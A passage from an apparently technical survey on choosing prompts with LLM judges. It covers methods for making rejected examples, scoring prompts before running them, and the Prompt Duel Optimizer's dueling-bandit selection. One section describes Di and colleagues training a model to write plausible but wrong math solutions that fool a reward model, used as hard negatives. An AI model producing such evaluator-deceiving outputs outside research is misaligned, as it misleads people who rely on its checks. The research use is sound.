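| Shift the task | "Write the customer a three-sentence reply: the problem, what the agent did, what remains to be done." | The result is a letter to the customer | The purpose matters, even if the wording is nearly the same |

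A judge could catch the dropped constraint by checking the prompt against a list of topics. That check would miss the shifted task and the contradiction, because both prompts still name all three topics. A judge that is shown all four examples is therefore less likely to rely on a simple rule such as counting keywords. The failures in the table are predictions, and someone would need to run the prompts to confirm them.

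The kind of alteration can affect what a model learns. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) trained an image generator using deliberately degraded prompts for the rejected examples. Removing words at random gave the best match between text and image, while a degradation aimed at aesthetic quality gave the best-looking images. This suggests altering whatever the judge will have to assess. But careful alteration was not always necessary, since using an image from an unrelated prompt as the rejected one worked about as well as removing words.

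Another option is to mix prompts. In *Knowing How to Edit* (2025), a model splits two existing prompts into two parts each, recombines the parts and smooths the wording. The aim was to produce prompts of very different quality for training a prompt evaluator. Some of the new prompts may be as good as the originals, so they cannot all be treated as rejected examples.

### The closest test of the whole procedure

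No published experiment appears to have altered successful prompts, shown them to a judge as rejected examples and let that judge choose among new prompts. The nearest is by Levi, Brosh and Friedmann (2024), in *Intent-based Prompt Calibration*. Their system prepares a judge with a small number of labelled cases and then uses it to choose prompts for a writing task, without training any model:

1. A language model turns the writing task into a rating task, in which a judge gives each text a score from 1 to 5.
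2. The model invents boundary cases, which are texts that are hard to rate correctly. It aims for the top two scores, since good prompts differ mostly in that range.
3. A person labels the cases.
4. The system compares the judge's ratings with the labels, analyses the mistakes and rewrites the judge's instructions. It repeats these steps with new cases.
5. The finished judge scores the texts that each candidate prompt produces, and a model uses the scores to propose better candidates.

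Levi and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4 Turbo on two tasks, using 50 labelled cases to prepare each judge. For enthusiastic and reliable film reviews, the initial prompt scored 4.40 out of 5 and the system's prompts averaged 4.80. For sarcastic but positive reviews, the score rose from 4.28 to 4.92. Two competing methods prepared their judges with real film reviews instead of invented ones, and in three of four cases their prompts scored lower than the initial prompt. Levi and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of real reviews that deserved a 5, which gave the judges few examples of the best work.

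A separate test measured how much the invented cases helped in a classification task, where the prompt asked whether a film review contained a spoiler. Without them, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 83.3% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 72.6% to 62.6% for GPT-3.5.

The experiment differs from the procedure described here because the invented cases were reviews, not prompts, and the system used them to write rules for the judge instead of including them as examples in the judge's instructions. A model with a detailed hidden prompt labeled the cases in place of a person, and the final scores came from the same hidden prompt on only 50 test items. The gains therefore show that the judge learned that model's preferences, which may not match those of real users.

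Labeling the cases after creating them is worth copying, because an invented case that turns out well then gets a high score. The methods below decide beforehand that a case will be bad, so they have to make sure that it is.

### Ways to produce a convincing bad answer

These methods produce rejected answers, not rejected prompts, but the techniques carry over to prompts with little change.

#### Answering a different query

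In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) made rejected answers by changing the query slightly. A model first answers the original query normally, which gives the accepted answer. It then writes a new query that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original and answers it as well as it can. This second answer is used as the rejected answer to the original query. For instance, good instructions for descaling a kettle are a poor reply to someone who asked about a coffee machine. Both answers are well written, so a judge has to check whether they fit the query.

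To train a judge on these pairs, the researchers collected 15 judgments of each pair, kept one that chose the intended winner, and discarded the pair if none did. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the kept judgments and repeated the process with the improved judge. After five rounds, its accuracy on RewardBench had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%. The same process with human-labelled pairs reached 87.0%. On MT-Bench, however, the judge's agreement with people rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

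It would be simpler to ask a model for a bad answer. *Just Say What You Want* (2024) describes requesting an answer that deserves a stated lower score out of 10. *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (2024) proposes using one prompt to encourage good answers and another to encourage bad ones. Both approaches use the resulting pairs as training data. In a comparison by Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, a judge trained on directly requested bad answers scored 80.7% on RewardBench, while one trained using rewritten queries scored 83.8%. Perhaps the mistakes in deliberately bad answers are too obvious.

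The equivalent for prompts is to run a shifted prompt and use its answers as rejected answers for the original task. For example, the shop could use well-written letters to customers as rejected examples of notes for agents.

#### Breaking one criterion

A more controlled method starts from a list of criteria. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used queries that came with such lists, covering medicine, law and finance, creative writing, and complicated instructions. To produce the accepted answer, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a draft, GPT-4.1 checked it against every criterion, and Gemini revised it until it met them all.

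Gemini then wrote a version of about the same length that failed one or more chosen criteria and met all the others. GPT-4.1 checked each version. If a version still met a chosen criterion or failed any of the others, it went back to Gemini with an explanation. People who reviewed 100 of the finished cases agreed with 92% of the labels, so about one label in twelve may be wrong.

The researchers used these pairs only to test base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions, and predict how well each would perform after further training. Each model saw two solved examples and then chose the better answer in a new pair. On complicated instructions, DeepSeek-V3.1 was right 93.1% of the time when the rejected answer broke five criteria, but only 70.1% when it broke one. Even on the pairs with the most broken criteria, Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker model, averaged 41.4% across the four fields,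 which is worse than guessing.

#### Sound reasoning with a wrong answer

In mathematics, the most deceptive failure is a solution that reads well and ends in the wrong place. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to produce such solutions by reversing the usual reward. Leaving aside the exact weights, the reward was

- 1 + λ₁R + λ₂C for a properly formatted solution with a wrong answer,
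- λ₂C for a properly formatted solution with a correct answer,
- −1 for a badly formatted solution.

R is a trained reward model's score for the solution, C is a judge's score for the quality of the reasoning, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each counts. Both scores lie between 0 and 1. The model gets the highest reward for wrong solutions that the reward model scores highly. In one case, on its original scale, the reward model gave a wrong solution 3.34 and the correct one 3.21. The deceptive solutions mostly relied on false facts or misapplied theorems, whereas ordinary wrong solutions more often had visible gaps in their logic.

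Di and colleagues then used the deceptive solutions as rejected answers to fine-tune three other models, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Average scores across seven tests rose by 0.24 to 0.55 points, less than the 2.03% improvement given in the abstract. The averages fell by 0.5 to 3.9 points when the rejected answers were ordinary wrong solutions instead.

*Cooper* (2025) uses a simpler version that needs no special model. An assistant model rewrites a correct solution to contain errors in the calculations or logic, while keeping its structure. *Cooper* uses these rewritten solutions to update a reward model during training.

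#### The model's default answer

The easiest rejected example to make is an unaltered model answer. Gao and Das (2024), in *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, paired a highly rated human answer with the answer the model gave without examples. They placed both in the model's input, with its own answer labelled as less preferred, and did not change its weights. In the most successful version, the model described the differences between the two answers before answering a new query.

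On questions from Reddit, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.583 with two good examples, 0.690 with one good answer and a low-rated human one, and 0.701 with one good answer and its own default answer. Gao and Das suggest that the default works so well because it shows faults the model really has, such as a lack of detail or feeling. People often vote down human answers for being rude, which these models rarely are.

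These scores came from a GPT-4 judge with positive and negative examples in its instructions, one of the few judges set up in the way described here. Its scores correlated with human labels at 0.58 on Reddit and 0.65 on StackExchange's cooking questions, but there was no comparison with the same judge without examples. The judge may also have learned to reward the same traits that the writing model had just learned to imitate. A more convincing test measured objectively whether models could write sentences containing five given words, with failed attempts as the negative examples. GPT-3.5-turbo's success rate rose from 81.0% with two good examples to 87.2%, and GPT-4's rose from 90.0% to 94.3%.

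In prompt selection, a bare prompt such as the shop's prompt A, "Summarise this chat," is the counterpart of a default answer. It is a useful rejected example if its results are worse, but that is less certain with a strong model that writes good summaries without detailed instructions.

The studies put their invented cases to quite different uses:

| Study | Source of the rejected case | Use |
|---|---|---|
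| Levi and colleagues | A model invents hard cases, which then receive labels | Rewriting a judge's instructions, no training |
| Wang, Kulikov and colleagues | A good answer to a rewritten query | Training a judge |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | An answer that breaks chosen criteria | Shown to base models, no training |
| Di and colleagues | A coherent solution with a wrong answer | Training models to solve problems |
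| Gao and Das | The model's default answer | Shown to the model that writes the answers, no training |

Results from training a judge do not transfer directly to a judge that only reads examples. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues started from about 20,000 queries, so a few bad pairs would hardly have mattered. A few bad examples would matter more to a judge with only ten in its instructions.

### When the altered prompt still works

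Suppose someone alters a good prompt in ten ways and labels all ten versions "rejected". If three of them still produce good answers, the judge sees three good prompts labeled as bad. This can easily happen because a capable model often makes up for a faulty prompt. For example, a model asked only for "the problem and what the agent did" may mention the pending replacement anyway.

Such wrong labels can be very damaging in training. When Di and colleagues removed the requirement that rejected solutions end in a wrong answer, fine-tuning lowered a model's average on five mathematics tests from 33.3 to 27.0. With the requirement in place, fine-tuning raised the average to 34.5. A judge that only reads its examples may react differently, but the negotiation experiment by Kwon and colleagues shows that flipped labels can mislead it too.

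An altered prompt may still work, so it should be run to confirm that it fails. The original and altered prompts should answer the same queries, with the results judged by people or checked against known correct answers. *Automatic Prompt Selection for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this idea to a whole pool of prompts. It uses questions with known answers to sort the prompts into good and bad ones for each question, since a prompt can fail on one question and succeed on another. It then trains an evaluator on the resulting pairs.

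Running an altered prompt on a single query is a weak test. If the prompt still succeeds on 80% of queries and one failure is enough to label it "rejected", the test will mislabel it 20% of the time. Requiring at least three failures out of five queries lowers that to about 6%, provided the failures are independent. The threshold should also account for the original prompt's success rate, because an altered prompt that succeeds on eight queries out of ten is hardly a failure if the original succeeds on nine.

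When there are no known answers and too few people to check the examples, another model can do some of the checking. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a test for judges in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, using pairs of agent runs, which are records of a model's messages, its use of software tools and the results. Three judges rated each run, a further review dealt with serious disagreements, and a separate comparison had to confirm the better run in each pair. None of the models that produced the runs served as judges. For prompt selection, the checking model should likewise be separate from the judge that will use the examples.

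### When the failure is too obvious

A rejected example doesn't improve a judge that would have rejected it anyway. *Reinforcement Learning without Human Feedback for Last Mile Fine-Tuning* (2024) includes an extreme case among its negatives, an incoherent jumble of the correct words. Such examples may help train a small reward model from scratch, but a general judge can already recognise incoherent text.

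In *Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026), a model read 20 pairs of accepted and rejected answers and wrote rules to explain the preferences. A judge then counted how many rules each new answer satisfied. On pairs where the rejected program contained a transplanted bug, the judge was right 98.0% of the time without the rules and 98.7% with them, so the rules had almost no room to improve its accuracy. On pairs of secure and vulnerable programs, the rules raised its accuracy from 45.0% to 66.7%.

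One remedy is to change only one thing at a time, as the results with one and five broken criteria suggest. Another is to test the judge on each altered prompt before showing it any examples. Prompts it already rejects with confidence can be left out. The most useful are the ones it wrongly accepts, as long as a run has confirmed that they fail.

To keep failures subtle, Wang, Hu and colleagues made small edits to the text of the highest-scoring runs without changing the recorded tool calls. They also applied fixed rules, such as dropping or swapping a constraint, changing a number or budget, or replacing one name with another. Across all the pairs, even the best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged only 70.0%, and GPT-5 averaged 68.5%. Edited runs made up 22% of the material and rule-based ones 8%. The rest were ordinary attempts, so these averages do not show how difficult the edits alone were.

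Smaller alterations avoid obvious failures, but they are also more likely to leave the prompt working, so more of the altered prompts will be wrongly labeled as rejected. It is therefore sensible to make many small alterations, run the resulting prompts, and discard most of them. The alterations should still be large enough for people to agree on which version is worse.

The hardest pairs also aren't always the best examples. Krishnan and colleagues used their rules to write prompts, and compared the answers with those of a model fine-tuned on many more pairs. When the prompt was a flowing description, rules from randomly chosen pairs won 69.8% of the comparisons, compared with 57.6% for pairs with a large difference in quality and 51.6% for pairs with a small difference. When the prompt was a numbered list, the pairs with a small difference did best, at 58.4%. A mixture of easy and hard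 failures is a reasonable choice until someone tests this with a judge.

### When the editing shows

Altered examples can also share signs of how they were made. An added contradiction might always come at the end of the prompt, or the model that makes the edits might overuse certain phrases. The judge may then learn to reject prompts that look edited. That rule separates the accepted and rejected examples perfectly, but it doesn't help the judge assess new candidates, because none of them has been deliberately made worse.

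The default-answer method carries this risk when the examples are meant for a judge. People wrote all the accepted answers and a model wrote all the rejected ones, so a judge could succeed by telling human writing from machine writing. That would not help in prompt selection, where a model writes every answer.

Some traces are easy to remove. Li, Ma and colleagues matched the length of their answers, and Di and colleagues penalised faulty formatting because their model could otherwise succeed with malformed solutions instead of plausible mistakes. But such controls can fail. In six of the seven groups of pairs built by Wang, Hu and colleagues, accepted and rejected runs had nearly the same average length. In the seventh, on refusing harmful requests, the rejected runs were almost twice as long, perhaps because complying takes more words than refusing.

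A more general remedy is to edit the accepted examples as well. The same model can reword a good prompt without changing its meaning, and running the new version can confirm that it still works. The examples should also be in mixed order, so that the rejected ones do not always come last. To test whether the judge still responds to signs of editing, one can give it harmlessly edited prompts that are not among its examples. If it rejects many of them, it has learned to detect the editing.

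If three of the ten altered prompts still pass their run, the shop can relabel them "accepted" and use them as examples. They were edited the same way as the seven failures, so the judge cannot use the editing to tell the two groups apart.

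## Scoring a prompt before it is run

Scoring prompts without running them saves model calls, but the scorer has to predict how a model will respond to each prompt. Of the four studies relevant to how well this works, two trained a small scorer on many thousands of records and two used a general language model as the scorer.

### Learning from records of past prompts

The approach goes back to Prompt-OIRL, which Sun and colleagues published in 2023. OIRL stands for offline inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out a reward from existing records alone. Each record contains a query q, a prompt p and a result r, which is 1 if the model's answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong.

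The records came from GPT-3.5-turbo, TigerBot-13B and LLaMA-2-7B answering arithmetic problems from GSM8K, SVAMP and MAWPS. GSM8K problems always need several steps, and the other two sets are easier. The six prompts ranged from short ones, such as "The answer is:" and "Let's think step by step:", to a long one about three experts who compare their reasoning.

The reward model converts the query and the prompt into two lists of 1,536 numbers that represent their meaning. A set of decision trees then turns these lists into a score s(p, q). Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

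loss = −average of [r log σ(s(p, q)) + (1 − r) log(1 − σ(s(p, q)))]

Here σ converts the score into a probability. The loss is small when the reward model gives a high probability to pairs that succeeded and a low one to pairs that failed. For a new query, the method scores every candidate prompt and runs only the one with the highest score. This choice requires neither the correct answer nor the answering model.

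Prompt-OIRL trains its reward model on successes and failures, which resemble accepted and rejected examples. With all six prompts, each dataset supplied between 36,000 and 90,000 records per answering model. Prompt-OIRL therefore shows what a trained scorer can learn from a prompt's text, but not what a few-shot judge would detect in it.

The table shows the share of problems solved, averaged over the three models and three datasets. Known prompts are those whose records the reward model was trained on.

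| How the prompt was chosen | One known prompt | Six known prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Best known prompt, used for every query | 47.5% | 59.4% |
| Answer in which the model was most confident | 47.5% | 56.0% |
| Reward model, choosing among the known prompts | 47.5% | 63.9% |
| Reward model, also choosing among 110 new prompts | 59.0% | 64.6% |

Sun and colleagues report a relative gain over the best known prompt of 24.3% (11.5 percentage points) with one known prompt and 8.8% (5.2 percentage points) with five.

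The larger gain probably has little to do with the reward model. If all the records come from one prompt, the part of the input that describes the prompt never changes, so decision trees cannot use it. The reward model should therefore give every candidate the same score for a given query. More likely, the new prompts were better than the average known one. Choosing the best of ten new prompts for each model and dataset, then using it for every query, would have solved 60.0% of the problems.

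Choosing among six known prompts is a cleaner test. A random choice would have solved 47.5% of the problems, and a perfect choice for each query would have solved 85.1%. The reward model's choices solved 63.9%, recovering 44% of the possible gain over random choice. Using the best single prompt for every query recovers 32% of that gain.

Sun and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-3.5-turbo on one of the easier datasets, though their tables are inconsistent about which one. The best single prompt solved 71.8% of its problems, and the reward model's choice among the six solved 85.5%. A much simpler method, which found the most similar training query and reused a prompt that had solved it, reached 85.3%. Much of the gain may therefore come from recognising familiar types of problem.

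A pairwise version, trained on pairs of one successful and one failed prompt for the same query, reached only 72.5%. This suggests that such pairs are not always the best material, although a judge shown the pairs may use them differently.

The reward model was less useful on unfamiliar problems. When the new prompts were also available, selecting prompts with a reward model trained on the same dataset solved 89.4% of the problems. This fell to 79.0% when Sun and colleagues trained the model on the other easy dataset, and to 71.5% when they trained it on GSM8K. Cutting the training queries from 15,000 to 1,500 lowered the result less, to 82.7%, but 1,500 queries with six prompts each still make 9,000 labelled records.

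A stronger answering model had less to gain. On MAWPS, GPT-4 solved 93.0% of the problems with the best single prompt and 97.6% when the reward model chose among the six prompts.

### How a language model compared as the judge

Sun and colleagues had each language model check answers it had already produced, without labelled examples, rather than judge prompts before they were run. Seeing the answers gave it more information than the reward model, which had to predict success before there was an answer.

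The table shows how often each was right about GPT-3.5-turbo's answers. The reward model had learned from five prompts.

| Dataset | Model checking its own answers | Reward model, known prompts | Reward model, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAWPS | 66.2% | 96.0% | 80.3% |
| SVAMP | 80.1% | 96.2% | 86.1% |
| GSM8K | 66.2% | 65.6% | 64.8% |

The models seem to have approved almost everything they wrote. LLaMA-2-7B, for example, correctly judged only 20.5% of its GSM8K answers, close to the share of problems it had solved. The models were also weak judges by 2026 standards, so the comparison is a poor guide to what a current judge could do.

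On GSM8K, the reward model was no better than GPT-3.5-turbo's own uncritical checks at predicting which multi-step problems GPT-3.5-turbo would solve, even with tens of thousands of records. For LLaMA-2-7B on the same dataset, the reward model was right 72.6% of the time, while always predicting failure would have been right about 80% of the time.

Scoring prompts without running them saved money. With 110 candidates, choosing and running one with GPT-3.5-turbo cost about $0.0006 per query, compared with $0.10 for running them all and having the model check the answers.

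### Filtering many rewrites down to a few

A scorer does not have to make the final choice. It can discard most of the candidates and leave a more accurate reward model to compare the answers from the rest. Nakamura, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs on a Budget*, call the cheap scorer a heuristic reward model. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites the user's request in 128 ways, adding instructions about the kind of answer wanted.
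2. The heuristic reward model scores each rewrite. It sees the text and the name of the model that will answer, but no answer.
3. The K rewrites with the best scores go to the answering model.
4. A second reward model reads the K answers and picks the best.

In one case, a medical spa owner asked for step-by-step instructions for a device, and the aim was a highly coherent answer. The winning rewrite was a request for steps that were "concise, easy to understand, and seamlessly connected". The method doesn't change the answering model, but it does require training the heuristic reward models, on about 100,000 samples for each writing quality and 200,000 for each political leaning.

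The aim was for each answer's score to match a target exactly, rather than to get the highest possible score. For writing quality, the targets were levels from 0 to 4 for verbosity, coherence or complexity. For political leaning, they were levels from 0 to 5 for left, centre or right.

The table shows the success rate for one target when only one rewrite reached the answering model (K = 1). Beam search and greedy search rewrite the request over several rounds, building on earlier results.

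| Search method | Writing, random rewrite | Writing, filtered | Political, random rewrite | Political, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 24.0% | 31.0% | 17.0% | 20.7% |
| Beam search | 25.3% | 30.0% | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| Greedy search | 26.7% | 30.0% | 24.3% | 21.0% |

Filtering helped every time for writing quality, but it lowered the success rate of both multi-round searches for political leaning. The results varied by up to six points between sets of 100 queries, so several of these differences are uncertain.

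Chance explains much of the success. The researchers drew the targets at random from five levels for writing and six for politics, so answers unrelated to the target would match it about 20% of the time for writing and 17% for politics. The unmodified request did only slightly better, at 21.7% and 17.7%. A rate of 31.0% improves on that, but most answers still missed the target. With three targets at once, no method succeeded more than 2.3% of the time.

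Nakamura and colleagues found that filtering generally helped when K, the number of rewrites sent to the answering model, was one, two or four. As K approached 16, randomly selected rewrites began to do better. The researchers attribute this to the heuristic reward model being only approximate and a random selection being more varied. With 16 answers to compare, the second reward model can find a good one by itself, unless the filter has already removed the rewrite that would have produced it.

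The experiment has two other weaknesses. The second reward model was also the final measure of success, so the study shows that one trained model can predict another's scores, not that people preferred the answers. Nakamura and colleagues also assume that rewriting takes little compute compared with answering, but in the experiment Llama-3.3-70B did both. Making 128 rewrites to avoid generating 15 answers saves compute only if the model that writes them uses much less of it than the model that answers.

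### Judging prompts with scored examples in view

The judge in *AtelierEval* (2026) is closer to a few-shot judge, because it is a general language model that reads scored examples. The benchmark measures how well people and models write prompts for image generators. Its 360 tasks involve turning a loose request into a prompt, meeting a list of constraints, or describing a given picture well enough to recreate it.

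The judge rates each prompt from 1 to 5 for clarity, creative detail, use of visual terms, and how well it turns an abstract aim into something visible. It rates the resulting image separately. Before each rating, it retrieves the three most similar examples from a collection. Each example has scores that experts agreed on and a short reason for every score. The examples cover the whole scale instead of being marked only as accepted or rejected.

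Three other experts rated 360 prompts and their images, one pair for each task. The average rank correlation between GPT-5.4's ratings and theirs rose from 0.55 without examples to 0.81 with examples, close to the 0.83 among the experts. The share of GPT-5.4's ratings within one point of the experts' rose from 67% to 95%. These figures combine ratings of prompts and images, so the agreement on prompts alone could be higher or lower.

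This is a far larger gain than most judges got from examples in the experiments described earlier. A test with GPT-5.2 suggests that the choice of examples matters:

| Examples shown to GPT-5.2 | Rank correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Three at random | 0.62 |
| The same three every time | 0.68 |
| The most similar one | 0.63 |
| The three most similar | 0.79 |
| The four most similar | 0.78 |

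The examples corrected a particular fault in the judge, which without them gave too many 4s and 5s and could hardly distinguish good work from excellent work. But the test also made the examples unusually helpful. The collection contained a scored prompt for each of the 360 tasks, and the experts' ratings covered the same tasks, so the most similar example may often have been another prompt for the same task. A user with a new task and a dozen examples would probably see a smaller gain.

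A judge's agreement with experts also does not guarantee that the prompts it rates higher produce better results. On the loosely worded tasks, the judge gave GPT-5.2's prompts an average of 4.70 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's 3.38, but the images made from them scored practically the same, at 4.27 and 4.23. Images were clearly worse only when the prompts were much weaker. Prompts by people with little experience averaged 2.58, and their images averaged 3.25.

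### Predicting whether a user will accept the answer

In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) had a judge predict people's reactions from even less information. They studied a language model system built into patient records at an academic medical centre, where staff could give each answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down. About 75,000 interactions yielded 878 usable ratings, a third of them rejections.

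GPT-4.1 acted as the judge. Before an answer was generated, it read the user's query and estimated, from 0 to 1, how likely the user was to accept the answer. In a second version, it also received the user's job and department, and the name of the answering model. Neither version included labelled examples.

The researchers measured the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen rejected case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen accepted one. Guessing gives 0.5. The judge's two versions scored 0.52 and 0.53, barely better than guessing.

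A simple statistical model, trained on earlier ratings and retrained each week, reached 0.719 over the following 19 weeks. It used the query, the user's job and department, and the answering model. It reached 0.715 without the query and 0.618 with the query alone. Ratings depended more on the user than on the query. Nurse practitioners rejected 17% of answers, physicians 33% and patient flow coordinators 69%. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine out of ten answers, while nurse practitioners rejected one out of 40.

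In one version, the judge received the user's job and department, but no information about how people in that job usually reacted. Labelled examples could have supplied this information, though the study did not try them. Users also rated only 1.6% of interactions, which left few ratings to learn from, and the users who gave ratings may not be typical.

These results do not transfer directly to choosing prompts, because the judge compared different queries, whereas a user choosing a prompt compares candidates for the same query. The user's job and department are then the same for every candidate, so they cannot by themselves show which prompt is better. They help only if preferences vary by job or department and the candidates differ in the relevant way. For example, they would help if physicians wanted detailed summaries, nurse practitioners wanted short ones, and the candidate prompts would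 produce summaries of different lengths.

### What a prompt's text can and cannot show

A judge can reliably tell whether a prompt states a requirement. In a separate check in *AtelierEval*, GPT-5.4 was right 97.6% of the time about whether a prompt included a given constraint. On the tasks with strict constraints, prompts that stated fewer requirements led to images that met fewer of them. Skilled people's prompts stated 78.1% of the requirements, and their images met 75.7%. GPT-5.2's prompts, written from a minimal instruction, stated 37.5%, and the images met 41.8%.

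Predicting how a particular model will react to a prompt is much harder from the text alone. Two image generators received the same prompts, written by GPT-5.2 for these tasks. Compared with passing on the task description unchanged, the prompts raised the share of requirements met from 32.2% to 38.6% with Flux.1 Pro but lowered it from 69.6% to 47.2% with GPT-Image-1. *AtelierEval* attributes the drop to a conflict with GPT-Image-1's own rewriting step, which changes the prompt before drawing. A scorer that reads only the text would miss this difference because it would give each prompt the same score for both generators.

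Language models differ in the same way. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5-turbo did best with "Let's think step by step:", LLaMA-2-7B with "The answer is:", and TigerBot-13B with an instruction to split the problem into smaller questions. You can't tell from reading these prompts which model each one suits.

The scorer therefore needs information about the answering model. Sun and colleagues used separate records for each model, and Nakamura and colleagues included the model's name in the input. But the name helps a trained scorer only if it has records from that model, and a general judge may have little information about a model released after the judge was trained. The equivalent for a judge would be to show it accepted and rejected prompts with their results from the answering model. None of the four studies tested this.

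Even with this information, a scorer cannot predict every result, because a model may answer the same query correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) therefore predicts the average reward a model would earn on a query, not the reward of a single answer. The 85.1% for perfect choice in the arithmetic experiment probably includes some lucky successes that no scorer could have predicted.

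A model's answers provide information that the prompt's text lacks. *TRPrompt* (2025), a later method that writes a prompt for each query, uses written feedback based on the model's answer and the correct one, so it has to run every prompt it assesses.

A sensible compromise is to use the judge to remove prompts that leave out a requirement or contradict themselves, then run several of the rest. The online shop, for example, could safely drop a prompt that never mentions outstanding actions. A few prompts that the judge ranked low are also worth running, because random rewrites eventually did better than filtered ones.

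## Choosing prompts by comparing their outputs: the Prompt Duel Optimizer

The most direct way to choose among a few promising prompts is to run them on the same queries and compare the answers. The simplest version compares two prompts at a time. In *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (SPO), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite the best prompt so far, ran the old and new versions on three queries, and asked a judge which answers better met the requirements. The winner went on to the next round, and SPO stopped after ten rounds.

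One wrong verdict in such a contest can permanently eliminate the best prompt. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) propose the Prompt Duel Optimizer (PDO), which lets losing prompts compete again and records every win and loss. PDO uses this record to decide which two prompts to compare next and which one to adopt at the end. It doesn't need known correct answers or retraining.

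PDO tests only one part of the procedure described here, selecting prompts by judging their answers. Its judge works from written criteria, and the instructions printed in the appendix contain no accepted or rejected examples. For open questions, the criteria are accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity. For multiple-choice questions, the judge has two sets of instructions. If the two prompts lead to different answers, it decides which answer is more correct. If the answers are the same, it decides which reasoning is better. The judge sees the two answers in random order, because judges can favour one position.

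### What counts as winning

Wu and colleagues treat choosing a prompt as a dueling bandit problem. In an ordinary bandit problem, a gambler uses the payouts so far to decide which of several slot machines to try next. In the dueling version, each trial shows only which of two options did better. For prompts, the unknown quantity is μ(i, j), the probability that the judge prefers prompt i's answer to prompt j's on a random query.

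A Condorcet winner is a prompt i that beats every other prompt j more than half the time, so μ(i, j) > 0.5. Such a prompt may not exist, so PDO uses the Copeland score, the number of opponents that a prompt beats more than half the time. The prompt with the highest score is the Copeland winner, and a Condorcet winner is always the Copeland winner.

The online shop's invented scores illustrate this. Suppose that for each of the five chats, the summary with the higher score wins the duel. The results for prompts B, C and D are as follows.

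| Prompt | Wins against B | Wins against C | Wins against D | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | – | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| C | 0 of 5 | – | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| D | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | – | 2 |

D beats both others, so it is the Condorcet winner. The shop chose B, however, because one terrible summary had pulled down D's average. In a duel, a terrible summary counts as one loss, just as a slightly worse one does. Ignoring the size of each win is useful if the judge's scores are unreliable, but it is a drawback if a few very bad answers would do real harm.

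Now suppose that B beats C on 60% of chats, C beats D on 55%, and D beats B on 65%. There is no Condorcet winner, and all three have a Copeland score of 1. PDO breaks the tie by average win rate, which is 55% for D and 47.5% for B and C. A consistent judge can produce such a cycle. If the judge ranks the prompts B, C, D on a third of the chats, C, D, B on another third, and D, B, C on the rest, each prompt beats the next one in the cycle two-thirds of the time.

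### Deciding which prompts to compare

Twenty prompts make 190 pairs, so 25 duels for every pair would take 4,750 judgments. In its main settings, PDO uses 750 judgments, in 30 rounds of 25 duels. It needs fewer because it chooses the duels with Double Thompson Sampling, an algorithm that concentrates on prompts that may still be the best.

Let Wᵢⱼ be the number of times prompt i has beaten prompt j, and Nᵢⱼ the number of duels between them. The algorithm uses these counts in two ways. It sets an upper and a lower bound on each win rate,

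Wᵢⱼ / Nᵢⱼ ± √(α log t / Nᵢⱼ),

where t is the number of the round and α is 1.2. It also draws random values for the win rate from the distribution Beta(Wᵢⱼ + 1, Wⱼᵢ + 1). Before the first duel, this distribution makes every win rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. As results come in, it narrows around the observed rate.

Each round has four steps:

1. For every prompt, count the opponents it might still beat, meaning those for which its upper bound is at least 0.5. Keep only the prompts with the highest count.
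2. For each prompt that remains, draw a random win rate against every opponent and count the draws of at least 0.5. The prompt with the most becomes the first contestant.
3. List the opponents that the first contestant has not clearly beaten, meaning those for which its lower bound is 0.5 or less. Draw a new random win rate for each of them against the first contestant. The opponent with the highest draw becomes the second contestant.
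4. Run both prompts on a batch of queries, let the judge pick a winner for each, and update the counts.

For example, suppose that by round 10, B has beaten C in 14 of 20 duels. The observed win rate is 0.70, but the margin is 0.37 either way, so C remains a possible opponent. If B had instead won 70 of 100 duels, the margin would be 0.17 and the lower bound 0.53, so the algorithm would stop comparing this pair for the time being. The margin grows slowly with the number of rounds, so by round 30 the lower bound would fall just below 0.5 and C could face B again.

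The random draws keep the algorithm from settling too early on a prompt that won its first duels by luck. A prompt with few duels has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and another duel.

### Rewriting the leading prompts

Selection can only find the best prompt in the pool, so PDO also changes the pool. After rounds 10 and 20, it removes the ten prompts with the lowest Copeland scores. A model then writes ten new prompts based on the three leaders, following a tip such as:

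- keep the prompt and add further guidance,
- change only a few words,
- add one to three worked cases,
- change the tone or emphasis.

Wu and colleagues compared the final winning prompts with and without rewriting on 16 reasoning tasks. Rewriting significantly raised accuracy on eight tasks, by up to 6.2 percentage points. On four others, it lowered accuracy by less than a point, which could be due to chance.

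Some of the gains may come from worked examples rather than better wording. On Web of Lies, a task about who in a chain of people is telling the truth, one prompt with general advice reached 85.2% accuracy. Another, which also included two worked examples, reached 100%.

PDO rewrites prompts much as one would to make rejected examples, but it aims to improve them. A rewrite that loses most of its duels could serve as a rejected example for a judge of prompts. Its label would be based on the duel results instead of an assumption that the rewrite fails, but it would be only as reliable as the judge that decided the duels.

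### Results without labels

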